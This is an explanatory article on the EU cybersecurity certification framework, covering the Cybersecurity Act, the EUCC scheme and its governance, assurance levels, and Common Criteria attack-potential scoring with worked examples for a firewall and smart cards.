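# Cybersecurity certification of digital products and AI systems: the EU framework and its reform

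## What a cybersecurity certificate is and why the EU has common rules

A cybersecurity certificate is a formal statement by an independent body that a digital product, service or organisation meets stated security requirements. The European Union has had common rules for these certificates since 2019, when the European Parliament and Council adopted the *Cybersecurity Act* (Regulation (EU) 2019/881). The Act gave ENISA, the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, a permanent mandate and created the European cybersecurity certification framework, under which the EU makes and runs certification schemes. Each scheme is a full set of rules for evaluating, certifying and supervising one kind of product, service or organisation. The first EU scheme, EUCC, covers hardware and software products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. Vendors have been able to use it since 27 February 2025, and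 its use is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *EU cybersecurity certification framework*.

Under the Act, a European certificate attests that someone has evaluated a product, service or process for compliance with the specific requirements of one scheme. It does not cover any kind of attack that those requirements leave out, so it means less than the everyday word suggests. The Act also contains a warning that a certificate's assurance level, which indicates how deep the evaluation went, "as such does not measure the security" of the product.

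### The certificate and its near relatives

A smart meter can illustrate how certification differs from the activities around it. It records a household's electricity or gas use and sends the readings to the energy company over a network. Many models also accept commands, including one to cut the supply, so an attacker who can forge commands to a whole series of meters could do damage well beyond one house.

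A laboratory tests the meter by opening a sample, probing its chips and sending it malformed messages, then reports what it tried and what happened. In certification, a body checks these findings against fixed requirements and issues a formal document taking responsibility for the result. Common Criteria, the international standard ISO/IEC 15408 for stating and evaluating the security of IT products, covers only evaluation, not certification. ENISA noted in *Transitioning Existing Certification Schemes to the Emerging EU Certification Framework* (2019) that many of the evaluation criteria call for expert judgment, on which two laboratories may differ, and that a certification body can make their findings more consistent.

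The Act also allows the manufacturer to evaluate its own meter against the requirements of a scheme. This is called conformity self-assessment. It is weaker than certification because the company judging the meter also profits from a good result. It is still much better than a promise of strong security on the box, because the scheme provides a clear reference for the assessment. Without common schemes, consumers sometimes had to trust a declaration of security based on a self-assessment with no such reference (ENISA, 2025).

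A national accreditation body accredits a laboratory by attesting that its staff are competent to examine products such as meters. The body does not examine the products itself. If a manufacturer advertises that an accredited laboratory tested its product, customers learn that the laboratory is competent but not whether the product passed.

A consumer label is a mark on a product or its packaging. It may summarise a certificate or rest only on the vendor's own assertion. Before the Act, the consultancy PwC interviewed industry and certification authorities for the Commission. PwC's *ICT Security Certification and labelling* reports a general problem with labels from these interviews: users misread those that are too simple and cannot understand those that are too complex.

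A legal duty to make a product secure is different from a duty to have it certified. A law can require a meter to be secure and let the manufacturer choose how to prove it, or it can require a certificate. Certification under the EU framework is voluntary by default, but other EU laws may make it compulsory. Where no certificate is required, an uncertified meter may still comply with the law. A certified meter may also break the law, because its certification scheme may not cover every rule that applies to it.

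The phrase "certified smart meter" is ambiguous. PwC found that Britain and France assessed the meter as a single product, while Germany required certification of the whole infrastructure around it, including the gateway through which meters communicate. A reader therefore has to check the certificate's target of evaluation, meaning the exact product, version and configuration it covers, which is often only part of what the buyer receives.

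### Why sellers have little reason to pay for security

A buyer can compare the price and the display of two meters, but not the quality of the code that checks incoming commands. The Commission based its economic case for common rules on this problem in its 2017 impact assessment for the Act. Vendors know far more than their customers about the security of what they sell, so customers choose by price or by the vendor's reputation. A manufacturer that spends more on security then has to charge more without being able to show what the extra money buys, and it loses sales to a competitor that spent less. The Commission warned that this would create a race to the bottom. A certificate is meant to prevent this by making security visible to buyers, but it works only if they trust the issuer and have some idea of what the requirements were.

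The evidence for this account varies in strength. In a survey of consumers in 21 markets, 62% believed that makers of connected home devices had designed them with online security in mind, but researchers at the security company Symantec found vulnerabilities in 50 such devices. An ENISA survey in which 27 of 33 respondents said that well-designed certification could increase transparency is weaker evidence, because the respondents came from the certification community (authorities, laboratories, vendors and users of certified products). Even perfect information would not lead all consumers to buy the safer product. In a Eurobarometer poll, 27% of respondents were ready to pay more for better security and privacy, while a further 34% took these features into account but would not pay extra.

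The smart meter only partly fits the theory. Industry representatives told PwC that a label would be of little use to energy suppliers, who buy meters by the million and understand their security specifications well. That seems right about labels, but operators of critical infrastructure also reported, in a survey for the 2017 impact assessment, great difficulty establishing whether a vendor's security information was accurate. A large buyer may know exactly what to ask for and still have to rely on the vendor's word that the product meets the specification. An independent evaluation helps with this, and if buyers share one, they don't each have to pay to repeat the same tests.

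### Europe before 2019

One evaluation can serve several countries only if their buyers and authorities accept the same certificate, and often they did not. Britain, then still a member state, certified smart meters under a national scheme called Commercial Product Assurance (CPA). France used the Certification de Sécurité de Premier Niveau (CSPN), which its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, had set up in 2008 as a faster and cheaper alternative to Common Criteria. Germany used Common Criteria, but with its own protection profile, a document that sets the security requirements for a class of products. None of the three recognised the others' certificates for meters. *Cybersecurity EU agency and certification framework* (2017), a factsheet released when the EU presented its plans, used these three countries to illustrate the problem.

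Europe did have a recognition agreement, called SOG-IS after the Senior Officials Group Information Systems Security. Its 2010 text replaced one from 1999, according to ANSSI's *International Agreements*. Twelve member states and Norway took part in 2017, and by 2019 there were 17 participants. The agreement was meant to let a product certified by one participant be used in the others without further evaluation. Some participants issued certificates, while others had no approved scheme and only accepted them. Common Criteria grades the thoroughness of an evaluation on seven levels, and SOG-IS recognition generally stopped at the fourth. Above that, it covered only smart cards and similar devices, and hardware in a tamper-resistant casing, for which ENISA's examples included smart meters.

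Meter manufacturers probably had to certify three times because the SOG-IS agreement covered certificates under Common Criteria and an older standard, ITSEC, whereas CPA and CSPN were national schemes with their own methods. The agreement's small membership cannot explain the repeated certification, since Britain, France and Germany all belonged to it and it could cover meters. Makers of VPN products, which encrypt traffic between networks, had the same problem. Their products usually held certificates against internationally agreed profiles, but France still typically asked for a CSPN certificate, which cost around EUR 80,000 and took six to nine months.

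None of PwC's interviewees supported extending SOG-IS to every member state as a remedy. They objected that decisions would need unanimity and that Common Criteria was too slow and expensive for many products. Some states were also too small to justify a certification authority of their own. One interviewee estimated that a complete national scheme, with one authority and two laboratories, would cost about EUR 5 million.

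In a response paper, CEER (2024), the European energy regulators' association argued that some member states had already developed successful certification for smart meter systems through long and detailed work, and that existing rules should stay in force. Governments can also partly reduce the differences between national schemes themselves. ANSSI's *BSZ CSPN mutual recognition agreement* provides for recognition between the French scheme and its German counterpart, both of which limit the evaluation to a fixed time. But such agreements leave out every country that does not sign, which is the main argument for certification at EU level.

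### The costs of 2017 and the promises of 2019

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Evaluation* (2026), a review of how the Act has worked, reconstructs the situation before the law. A smart meter manufacturer faced costs of around EUR 1 million to certify products in three countries. A Common Criteria certificate at the lowest level could take six months and cost EUR 20,000. At higher levels, the process could take up to two years and cost at least EUR 500,000. By then, the manufacturer had often released a new version of the product.

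These figures are based on little evidence. PwC's notes attribute the EUR 1 million to an industry interviewee who did not specify what it covered. In PwC's own case study, certification cost about EUR 150,000 each in Britain and France and much more than EUR 1 million for the German gateway, or over EUR 1.3 million in total. The EUR 500,000 was an estimate by the smart-metering industry, which had an interest in showing that certification was expensive. The order of magnitude is still plausible, and the effect on trade was visible. PwC heard that only one of the largest German meter companies was seeking certificates for other markets.

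According to EUbusiness's summary, the Act promised vendors a single process and a certificate valid in all member states. The Commission expected costs to fall by up to 80% for some products, including smart meters. For cloud services, it expected certification to take four to six months instead of up to nine, and the public sector to save EUR 1.1 billion a year.

The promised 80% saving was realistic for companies that sell in many countries with separate requirements. If every national certificate costs the same, a single certificate saves 80% only for a company that would otherwise need five. In PwC's example, a company that sells meters in Britain and France pays EUR 300,000 for two certificates and would pay EUR 150,000 for one under a common scheme, a saving of half. PwC's figures for alarm systems reach 80%, with the cost of access to the whole of Europe falling from EUR 200,000 to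 300,000 down to EUR 40,000 to 60,000. A company that sells only at home would save nothing. The EUR 1.1 billion figure is harder to defend. PwC took it from an earlier estimate of what public bodies overpay because they depend on a single IT supplier, and a security certificate reduces that dependence only slightly, if at all.

### The laws around the framework, and its revision

Three later laws have changed what a certificate might be useful for. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets mandatory security requirements for digital products on the EU market, which the manufacturer of the smart meter must meet. Its reporting obligations took effect on 11 September 2026, as the Commission announced in *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). The NIS2 Directive, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, requires organisations in critical sectors, such as the company that runs the electricity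 grid, to manage risks and report incidents. Article 15 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and cybersecure.

On 20 January 2026, after an evaluation found that certification schemes were being produced more slowly than planned, the Commission proposed to repeal the 2019 Act and replace it with *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), which would also cover the security of ICT supply chains. Negotiations were continuing at the end of November 2026. By then, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), a French trade press article, member states had dropped the idea of designating particular non-EU countries as cybersecurity risks, although Chinese suppliers such as Huawei could still face restrictions in critical infrastructure.

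## Who writes a scheme, who tests and who supervises

The 2019 Act sets out how a scheme is created and who may work under it until the Parliament and the Council agree on a replacement. The current amended text separates writing, testing and supervision (EUR-Lex, 2025). ENISA drafts a scheme, the Commission adopts it, laboratories and certification bodies apply it, and an authority in each member state supervises them. In practice, some organisations have several of these roles at once.

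### From a request to a regulation

The Commission first publishes a Union rolling work programme, which lists products and services that could benefit from a scheme. It must justify each entry, for example by market demand, new threats or the risk that national schemes will diverge. The Act required the first programme by 28 June 2020, but the Commission published it only in early 2024, together with EUCC. EUCC therefore began outside the programme, which the Act permits in justified cases.

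The Commission can ask ENISA to draft a scheme, known as a candidate scheme, and ENISA must then do so. The European Cybersecurity Certification Group (ECCG), made up of representatives of the national authorities, can also ask, but ENISA may refuse if it gives reasons. To write the draft, ENISA sets up an ad hoc working group of 20 to 30 people from vendors, users, laboratories, standards bodies and regulators. According to ENISA, this takes the group 9 to 12 months. ENISA publishes the draft for comment, revises it and asks the ECCG for an opinion. It must take "utmost account" of this opinion but may depart from it, and it may send the draft to the Commission even if the ECCG gives no opinion.

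The Commission turns the draft into an implementing regulation, a kind of law it can adopt without a vote in the Parliament. It consults the public again, and a committee of member state representatives votes on the text. Governments can only advise on ENISA's draft, but a large enough majority of them can block the Commission's regulation. This probably explains why Philippe Blot, deputy head of ENISA's certification unit, thought it so important to have national officials in the EUCC working group, although they were formally only observers. The Parliament has much less influence, but since an amendment took effect in February 2025, it can ask for information on a draft every three months.

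The months the working group spent on EUCC were a small part of the total time the scheme took. ENISA produced a first candidate scheme in 2020, and the Commission adopted the regulation in January 2024.

Some members of the working group had a commercial interest in the result. The chip maker STMicroelectronics helped draft EUCC and later became the first company to obtain a certificate under it. The testing company Applus+ told ENISA that membership gave it early access to the draft requirements and time to prepare. The Act requires outside experts to declare their interests at each meeting and to stay out of discussions and votes on the items concerned. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude laboratories from most of the group's discussions, because the group writes rules for laboratories. The public consultations are probably a better safeguard, because they let competitors read the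 same drafts and object to them.

### What a scheme has to contain

The Act lists 22 elements of a scheme. A scheme must define its scope and purpose and refer to the standards that evaluators will apply. If no suitable standard exists, it can refer to technical specifications or set its own requirements. It must also describe the evaluation methods, specify any assurance levels it uses (basic, substantial or high) and indicate whether vendors may assess themselves.

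Other elements cover the period after a certificate is issued, including how long it can remain valid, how certified products are monitored, how newly discovered vulnerabilities are handled and what happens if a product fails to comply. A scheme with a mark or label must set the conditions for its use. A scheme for products must serve ten security objectives where they apply. For example, a product should be secure by default, contain no known vulnerabilities and record who has accessed which data.

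The Act allows self-assessment only at level basic. EUCC omits that level, after what Blot described as intense discussions, so vendors cannot assess their own products under it.

EUCC also leaves many of the security requirements to the vendor. For each product, the vendor writes a security target stating which security functions the laboratory will check and how thoroughly. The vendor can base it on a protection profile, though many products do not need one. For some categories, the regulation makes a particular profile compulsory, according to ENISA's FAQ. Blot summarised EUCC as mostly about how to certify and much less about what to certify. Two EUCC certificates at the same level can therefore confirm quite different things, depending on the security target.

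State-of-the-art documents and guidelines supplement the regulation. Laboratories must follow the state-of-the-art documents, which the Commission can change only through the same committee procedure as the regulation itself. Guidelines are not binding and need only the approval of an ECCG subgroup. Rasma Araby of atsec, a company that both evaluates and certifies products, told ENISA that the guidelines on managing vulnerabilities should eventually become binding, but she was glad companies could try them first.

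The Act contains little on how to keep a scheme up to date, and the Commission had to amend EUCC before anyone could use it. The EUCC ISAC, an association of about 50 members, now does much of the technical drafting. It is open to companies that are certifying their products under the scheme or preparing to do so. These companies help write the rules for their own products, although the ECCG subgroup reviews the drafts.

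Once a European scheme applies, national schemes for the same products lose their effect on a date set in the regulation, and member states may not create new ones. Existing national certificates remain valid until they expire.

### A smart meter gateway under EUCC

A vendor seeking an EUCC certificate first chooses an assurance level that fits the product's intended use and risks. It then writes the security target, documents how it will handle vulnerabilities and patches, and chooses a laboratory. EFR, a German manufacturer that obtained a certificate for the SGH-S smart meter gateway, chose the level "high" and the German laboratory SRC Security Research & Consulting.

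SRC evaluated the gateway. The certification body of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) issued the certificate on 20 March 2026, valid for eight years. ENISA then published it with the security target and the certification report. The entry's title, ENISA's *EUCC-3087-2026-03-0002* (2026), is the certificate number. In it, 3087 identifies BSI's certification body, and the last digits indicate that body's second certificate of the year. EFR's *The first EUCC-certified smart meter gateways are now available* (2026) describes the device as the first gateway in Germany to obtain an EUCC certificate.

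BSI also supervises the certificate, because it is Germany's national certification authority. If EFR discovers a vulnerability that may affect compliance, it has to inform the certification body, which then informs the authority. The authority can audit EFR, enter its premises, impose penalties and withdraw the certificate.

All member states have to recognise this certificate, but the requirements behind it are still largely German. SRC evaluated the gateway against a protection profile with a BSI number from 2014, the kind of national requirement that divided the market before 2019. French authorities must accept that the gateway meets the German profile, but French grid operators can still ask for something else. A common scheme removes the need to certify a product twice against the same requirements, but countries can still set different ones.

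### Accreditation, authorisation and notification

The Act calls both laboratories and certification bodies "conformity assessment bodies". They must complete two or three easily confused steps before they can work under EUCC.

| Step | Who carries it out | What it establishes | When EUCC requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | National accreditation body | The body is competent and impartial | Always |
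| Authorisation | National certification authority | The body meets extra requirements for demanding evaluations | Only for level high |
| Notification | National certification authority | The Commission can add the body to its public list | Always, after the other steps |

Accreditation relies on general international standards, ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories and ISO/IEC 17065 for certification bodies, and lasts at most five years. Accreditation is not yet fully uniform. European Accreditation, the network of national accreditation bodies, reported that it had found several issues its members needed to agree on after two years of experience with EUCC, especially in accrediting laboratories. It arranged a workshop with ENISA for April 2026 to discuss them.

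To be authorised, a laboratory must show that it can judge whether a product would resist skilled and well-equipped attackers. It also needs expertise in the relevant technical domain and must be able to protect sensitive information. Laboratories with the same status may therefore not be able to evaluate the same products. BSI's *List of notified conformity assessment bodies (CABs)* includes both SRC and atsec's German laboratory for level high. SRC's entry covers smart cards and hardware in protective casings, while atsec's covers neither.

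Notification involves no further examination. It puts the body in the Commission's NANDO database, where vendors can look for a laboratory.

Even with these steps, the vendor still chooses who will examine its product. Applus+ runs both a laboratory and a certification body, which may share some staff roles but must have separate systems and procedures. EUCC also required the company to separate its consultants from its evaluators, so that the same team does not advise a vendor and then judge the result.

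### Who may certify at level high

An accredited certification body, public or private, can issue certificates at the basic and substantial levels, unless the scheme reserves the task for public bodies. At the high level, the Act gives the task to the national certification authority. Another body can issue a certificate at this level only if the authority has approved that particular certificate in advance (prior approval) or has delegated the task to that body in general (general delegation).

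Member states have used this freedom in different ways. In Germany, BSI issues certificates at level high itself. In Spain, the authority's certification body does so free of charge. The Netherlands relies on private certification bodies, which charge a fee. Applus+ had its laboratory authorised in both Spain and the Netherlands, partly to give its customers a choice. The laboratory and the certification body can also be in different countries. TrustCB, a Dutch certification body, lists a certificate for an NXP chip platform that the German laboratory TÜV Informationstechnik evaluated. The authorities in Sweden and Cyprus have chosen only to supervise. Sweden's authority used to certify products under the older international agreements but is leaving EUCC certification to private companies.

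Prior approval lets the authority stop a bad certificate before it reaches the market, but only if the authority has enough experts to understand each evaluation. If it approves everything without a close look, the procedure only adds delay. General delegation is faster but hard to distinguish from authorisation, since a certification body already needs the authority's authorisation to issue EUCC certificates at level high.

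The authorities themselves find these terms unclear. Christin Hartung-Kümmerling, who heads the BSI division that authorises and supervises conformity assessment bodies, told ENISA that every member state using one of the two models applies a slightly different concept. If she could start again, she would demand clear definitions. She expects the differences to make it harder for countries to review each other's work.

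An authority that issues certificates itself also has to supervise its own staff. The Act requires it to keep the two activities strictly separate. BSI has a supervisory unit of about 20 people, most of whom work in Freital in Saxony, while BSI's certification body has its address in Bonn. However, when the unit was new, the certification body helped it understand its future tasks. That was sensible because few people have the necessary expertise, but it is also a good reason for someone outside BSI to check the arrangement.

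### How the authorities review each other

A certificate issued in one member state is valid in all of them, so each state depends on the others' supervision. The Act therefore requires the national authorities to review each other. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2540* sets out the procedure. Every five years, two authorities from other member states and the Commission examine each authority. They study a self-assessment questionnaire and other documents, conduct interviews and visit the authority for up to three working days. The authority can comment on the draft report. The ECCG receives the final version and endorses a summary for publication.

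The reviewers examine whether the authority keeps certification and supervision separate, how it supervises certificates and conformity assessment bodies, and whether the people who issue certificates at level high have enough expertise. They do not retest products, so they can find a poor procedure more easily than a wrong certificate. If they find problems, the ECCG can issue recommendations, but the Act's article on peer review gives it no power to suspend an authority.

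The regulation partly addresses Hartung-Kümmerling's concern. Its preamble states that at least one of the reviewing authorities should use the same approach to level high as the authority under review. This helps less if, as she reports, countries understand the same approach differently.

Germany volunteered for a pilot review in May 2025, which authorities from Belgium, Cyprus and Estonia carried out with the Commission, according to ENISA's *The concept of Peer Reviews*. Germany and France had helped Cyprus build up its authority, so Cyprus was reviewing a country that had advised it. The later regulation requires reviewers to be independent and to disclose conflicts of interest, but with 30 participating countries and few experienced authorities, such connections will be hard to avoid. The first regular reviews, of Sweden, Belgium, Slovakia, Germany, Malta and Czechia, are due by the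 end of 2026. The last group, which includes France, has until the end of 2030.

### The schemes so far

EUCC is the only scheme that has completed the whole procedure. It is set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2025), which the European Commission adopted on 31 January 2024 and has since amended. Laboratories and certification bodies then had about a year to prepare before the scheme opened to vendors in February 2025. But Roland Atoui, founder of the laboratory Red Alert Labs, told ENISA that finding certification bodies ready to work with took him longer than expected.

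The scheme for cloud services, EUCS, is still a draft because of a dispute over sovereignty requirements. The scheme for 5G networks is not in use either. MLex's *EU review of cyber rules shows slow certification process, seven countries say* reports complaints from seven member states that the Act has produced only one scheme in six years.

Work on a scheme for digital identity wallets, apps for storing and sharing official documents, has moved further, although the wallets' specification is still changing. The working group first met in January 2025. In April 2026 ENISA opened a public review of the draft scheme and asked member states for comments to inform the ECCG's opinion. According to the draft, quoted in Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*, no wallet was yet in use and no suitable security standard was likely to exist by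 the end of the year.

The scheme for managed security services covers companies that handle security tasks for their customers. According to ENISA, the working group began on 13 October 2025. The public consultation on its draft ran until 13 September 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, the draft starts with incident response (help during and after a cyberattack) and has three assurance levels. Evaluators also have to assess the provider's staff, because the Act requires such a scheme to address their competence and integrity.

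By late November 2026, ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certificates* contained 134 entries, all from the 21 months since EUCC came into use. A few are protection profiles, so the number of certified products is slightly lower. For comparison, STMicroelectronics alone manages more than 50 certifications. Most of the products are chips, smart cards and electronic travel documents, which European companies were already certifying under SOG-IS. The list also includes Cisco switches, Huawei routers, Hikvision cameras and a program for deleting files.

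At least eight certification bodies have issued certificates, judging by the certificate numbers. BSI's 2025 list for Germany has one certification body and three laboratories, all for the assurance level "high". The work is heavily concentrated. When ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certificates* had 112 entries, 28 of the first 50 carried the number 3090, which appears to belong to the French agency ANSSI. If so, France issues the most certificates but is in the last group for peer review.

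ENISA's list is convenient for looking up a product, but its certificate numbers are not always reliable. ENISA lists five products from Cisco, Huawei and NXP under the same number, but TrustCB, which issued the certificates, gives the Cisco and Huawei products different numbers in its own register. To be sure which certificate belongs to a product, a buyer should check with the certification body that issued it.

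## Assurance levels and how an evaluation measures resistance to attack

BSI's EUCC certificate for the EFR smart meter gateway has the assurance level "high". This level mainly describes what the evaluators had to do and how capable an attacker they had to imitate, rather than how secure the gateway is.

### Basic, substantial and high

The Cybersecurity Act, in the amended text on EUR-Lex, sets a minimum amount of work for each level.

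| Level | Risks the evaluation addresses | Minimum work |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Known basic risks of incidents and attacks | Review the technical documentation |
| Substantial | Known risks, and attackers with limited skills and resources | Check for publicly known vulnerabilities and test that the security functions work correctly |
| High | State-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources | Do the same checks, test the functions against the state of the art, and attempt to break in (penetration testing) |

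For a smart meter that accepts a command to cut the supply, an evaluator at level basic could read the manufacturer's description of how the meter checks commands. At level substantial, the evaluator would also check the meter's software for publicly known flaws and test whether the meter rejects a command without a valid signature. At level high, the evaluator would try to forge a command that the meter accepts.

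If one of these activities does not suit a product, the evaluator can replace it with another with the same effect. The assurance level should match the risk of the intended use, meaning how likely an incident is and how much harm it would do. The same chip may therefore need a higher level in a passport than in a toy.

A scheme can let manufacturers assess their own products, but only at level basic. The manufacturer then issues an "EU statement of conformity" and takes responsibility for the product's compliance with the scheme. It sends copies to the national certification authority and ENISA, and keeps the technical documentation available for the authority. All member states must recognise the statement, although no independent body has checked it. The EUCC regulation prohibits self-assessment.

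### What the evaluators work from

EUCC takes its method from Common Criteria, which has its own vocabulary. A firewall, a device that controls which traffic may enter a network, can illustrate the terms.

Under the European Commission's EUCC regulation, the target of evaluation can be a product "or part thereof", so a firewall vendor can submit the whole firewall or only its filtering software. The vendor's security target describes the security requirements, the threats to the firewall and the conditions in which customers will use it.

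A protection profile sets requirements for a whole category of products but lets each vendor choose how to meet them. A profile for firewalls might require the device to identify administrators before they change a rule. One vendor's security target could specify a password and another's a smart card. According to ENISA, a vendor can also use a profile not certified under EUCC, but the certification body then takes full responsibility for the result.

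Security targets contain two kinds of requirements. Functional requirements describe what the product has to do, such as locking an account after several failed logins. Assurance requirements describe how thoroughly the evaluator has to check that it does so. QIMA's *Mapping EUCC to Common Criteria* (2026), a guide from a testing company, lists the areas that assurance requirements cover: the security target itself, the product's design, the user instructions, the vendor's development process, functional tests and vulnerability analysis.

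Evaluating the development process can include checking physical security at the vendor's office, because an intruder who can alter the source code there does not need to attack the finished product. The *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), Common Criteria's official manual for evaluators, includes a sample checklist for such a visit. The checklist covers whether the fence is high enough, who watches the main entrance and whether anyone can open the emergency exit from outside.

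### Seven levels and five grades

The seven levels of Common Criteria, called evaluation assurance levels (EALs), are standard packages of assurance requirements. They are different from the three assurance levels in EU law. Common Criteria gives them these names:

- EAL1: functionally tested
- EAL2: structurally tested
- EAL3: methodically tested and checked
- EAL4: methodically designed, tested and reviewed
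- EAL5: semi-formally verified designed and tested
- EAL6: semi-formally verified design and tested
- EAL7: formally verified design and tested

A formal description is written in mathematical logic, so evaluators can check proofs based on it. A semi-formal description uses a restricted notation with defined meanings, such as a diagram of every state the product can be in and what causes it to change from one to another.

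A higher EAL therefore partly reflects more rigorous design documents. EUCC bases its levels on a narrower measure, the grade of the vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN), which Common Criteria divides into five grades. EUCC's "substantial" level corresponds to grades 1 and 2, and its "high" level to grades 3, 4 and 5.

| Grade | EUCC level | How the evaluator looks for weaknesses | Attacker the product must resist |
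|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Substantial | Searches public information for known weaknesses | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Substantial | Also analyses the product without a fixed plan, using experience of similar products | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.3 | High | Investigates parts of the design that raised concerns, and searches academic research | Enhanced-basic |
| AVA_VAN.4 | High | Examines all the design evidence according to a plan set in advance | Moderate |
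| AVA_VAN.5 | High | Uses the same planned approach but assumes a stronger attacker | High |

At every grade, the evaluator looks for possible weaknesses, then attacks the product to test whether an attacker of the relevant strength could use them. EUCC's "substantial" level therefore requires more than the Act's minimum, which includes penetration testing only at the "high" level.

The Common Criteria methodology describes five general ways security can fail. An attacker may bypass a control, for instance through a forgotten support interface, or tamper with the product by feeding it input it cannot handle. Direct attacks include guessing passwords. Monitoring attacks extract secrets from signals such as the device's power consumption. The fifth, misuse, can begin without an attacker, when unclear instructions lead an administrator to leave the product in an insecure state without noticing.

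Vendors and regulators can choose the EAL and the AVA_VAN grade separately. For example, the EU rules on digital identity wallets (in a copy published by Lexaris) call for an EAL4 evaluation of the component that protects the wallet's cryptographic keys, with vulnerability analysis comparable to AVA_VAN.5. But a vendor cannot combine the top AVA_VAN grade with minimal documentation, because the EUCC regulation requires the evaluation to include every other assurance requirement that the chosen grade depends on.

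QIMA equates EAL1 to EAL3 with the "substantial" level and EAL4 to EAL7 with "high". This is at best a rule of thumb, since the regulation defines the two levels only by the AVA_VAN grade. The Commission's choice seems right, because a buyer worried about attacks learns more from the strength of the attacks the evaluators considered than from the notation in the design documents.

Grades 4 and 5 are normally available only in two technical domains, smart cards and hardware devices with security boxes (tamper-resistant casings), and for product categories with a suitable protection profile listed in the regulation. Other products need an exception, and the national authority must approve the evaluation method in advance. A firewall outside both domains and without a listed profile can therefore normally reach only AVA_VAN.3. By contrast, a draft European standard for smart card platforms,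 iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026), covers only products designed for grade 4 or 5.

### Scoring an attack

Common Criteria defines words such as "basic" and "moderate" by attack potential, a score for the effort an attack needs, so that laboratories interpret them consistently. The evaluator gives points for five factors and adds them up. A high score is good for the vendor because it means the attack is difficult.

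Suppose that an evaluator manages to extract a firewall's secret administration key by measuring the device's power consumption. The Common Criteria methodology gives these points:

| Factor | What this attack needs | Points | Range in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Between two weeks and one month | 4 | 0 (up to one day) to 19 (over six months) |
| Expertise | One expert | 6 | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) |
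| Knowledge of the product | A document the vendor shares under a non-disclosure agreement ("restricted") | 3 | 0 (public) to 11 (known to only a few individuals) |
| Window of opportunity | Less than a day of access and fewer than ten devices ("easy") | 1 | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (at least a month or 100 devices) |
| Equipment | Power analysis tools ("specialised") | 4 | 0 (standard) to 9 (several kinds of custom-made equipment) |
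| **Total** | | **18** | |

The elapsed time covers the whole effort, from suspecting a weakness to carrying out the attack. The evaluator then compares the total with fixed thresholds:

| Score of the attack | Attack potential it needs | Grades the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Basic | None |
| 10 to 13 | Enhanced-basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 14 to 19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
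| 20 to 24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | All five |

At 18 points, the attack requires moderate attack potential. AVA_VAN.3 requires resistance only to attackers with enhanced-basic potential, so the firewall can still meet that grade. It fails AVA_VAN.4, which requires resistance to attackers with moderate potential. A product fails a grade if even one attack within that grade's attack potential succeeds.

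A firewall with this weakness could therefore obtain a certificate at level "high", even though an evaluator has extracted its key. In Common Criteria, such a flaw is a residual vulnerability, meaning a known weakness that an attacker of the assumed strength cannot exploit. This fits awkwardly with the Act's description of level "high", which refers to attackers with significant skills and resources. An expert who works for weeks with power analysis tools seems to fit that description. In the Commission's defence, the Act only requires an evaluation "intended to minimise" the risk of such attacks, and EUCC's label has to show the AVA_VAN grade next to the level. The grade is more useful to buyers than the level, because "high" covers AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5.

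The score also depends heavily on a few judgments. If the attack took up to two months instead of one, it would score 7 points for time and 21 in total, and the firewall would meet AVA_VAN.4. The firewall would also meet that level if the evaluator classified the vendor's document as "sensitive" instead of "restricted", because the total would rise to 22. A vendor therefore has a financial interest in arguing that its documents are well protected and that the attack needs rare skills.

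The score can also fall after certification. If someone posted the document online and ordinary equipment became enough for the attack, the total would drop to 11, even if an expert still needed a month. The firewall would then no longer meet AVA_VAN.3, the lowest grade for level high.

The methodology includes an example in which an attacker guesses a numeric code at a terminal. The code has four to six digits, no digit may appear twice, and sequences such as 7654 are not allowed. In the worst case, a user chooses only four digits, which gives 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possible codes. Removing the 14 rising and falling sequences leaves 5,026, so the attacker needs 2,513 attempts on average. The terminal locks for an hour after the sixth failed attempt, but it resets its counter after five minutes, so an attacker can make five attempts every five minutes without locking it. At 60 attempts an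 hour, the attack takes about 42 hours.

This attack needs no expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment, and Common Criteria gives it a score of 1. Applied strictly, its own table would give 2, with one point for the time and one for "easy" access. The difference does not matter here, because a product with such a weakness fails all five grades, but a difference of two or three points would have mattered for the firewall. Scores in real evaluations probably vary more, since even an official example with almost no room for interpretation can be a point off.

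The methodology acknowledges some of these limits. It states that its values are "not mathematically proven" and lets evaluators choose intermediate ones. It warns that several weaknesses with high scores may be much easier to exploit in combination. It also excludes attacks on the mathematics of a cryptographic algorithm, so evaluators check only whether the vendor has implemented the algorithm correctly.

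The table also has no row for the attacker's motivation. Extracting a key gets the same score whether it opens one household's meter or a region's electricity network. Whoever writes the security target or protection profile is supposed to consider the value of what the product protects when choosing the grade. If the vendor underestimates that value, the evaluators may test against too weak an attacker even if they do everything correctly.

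### Smart cards use a different table

An attacker can buy or steal a bank card and examine it for as long as necessary. Once one person has worked out an attack, others may be able to repeat it on millions of similar cards by following instructions. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) therefore separates two phases. Identification means developing the attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation means repeating it on another card, and the evaluator assumes that a different attacker does this with complete instructions. The final score adds the scores for both phases.

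An attack similar to the one on the firewall could get these points on a smart card:

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 3 (under a month) | 3 (under a day) |
| Expertise | 5 (expert) | 2 (proficient) |
| Knowledge of the product | 2 (restricted) | 0 (public) |
| Access to samples | 0 (fewer than 10) | 0 (fewer than 10) |
| Equipment | 3 (specialised) | 4 (specialised) |
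| **Total** | **13** | **9** |

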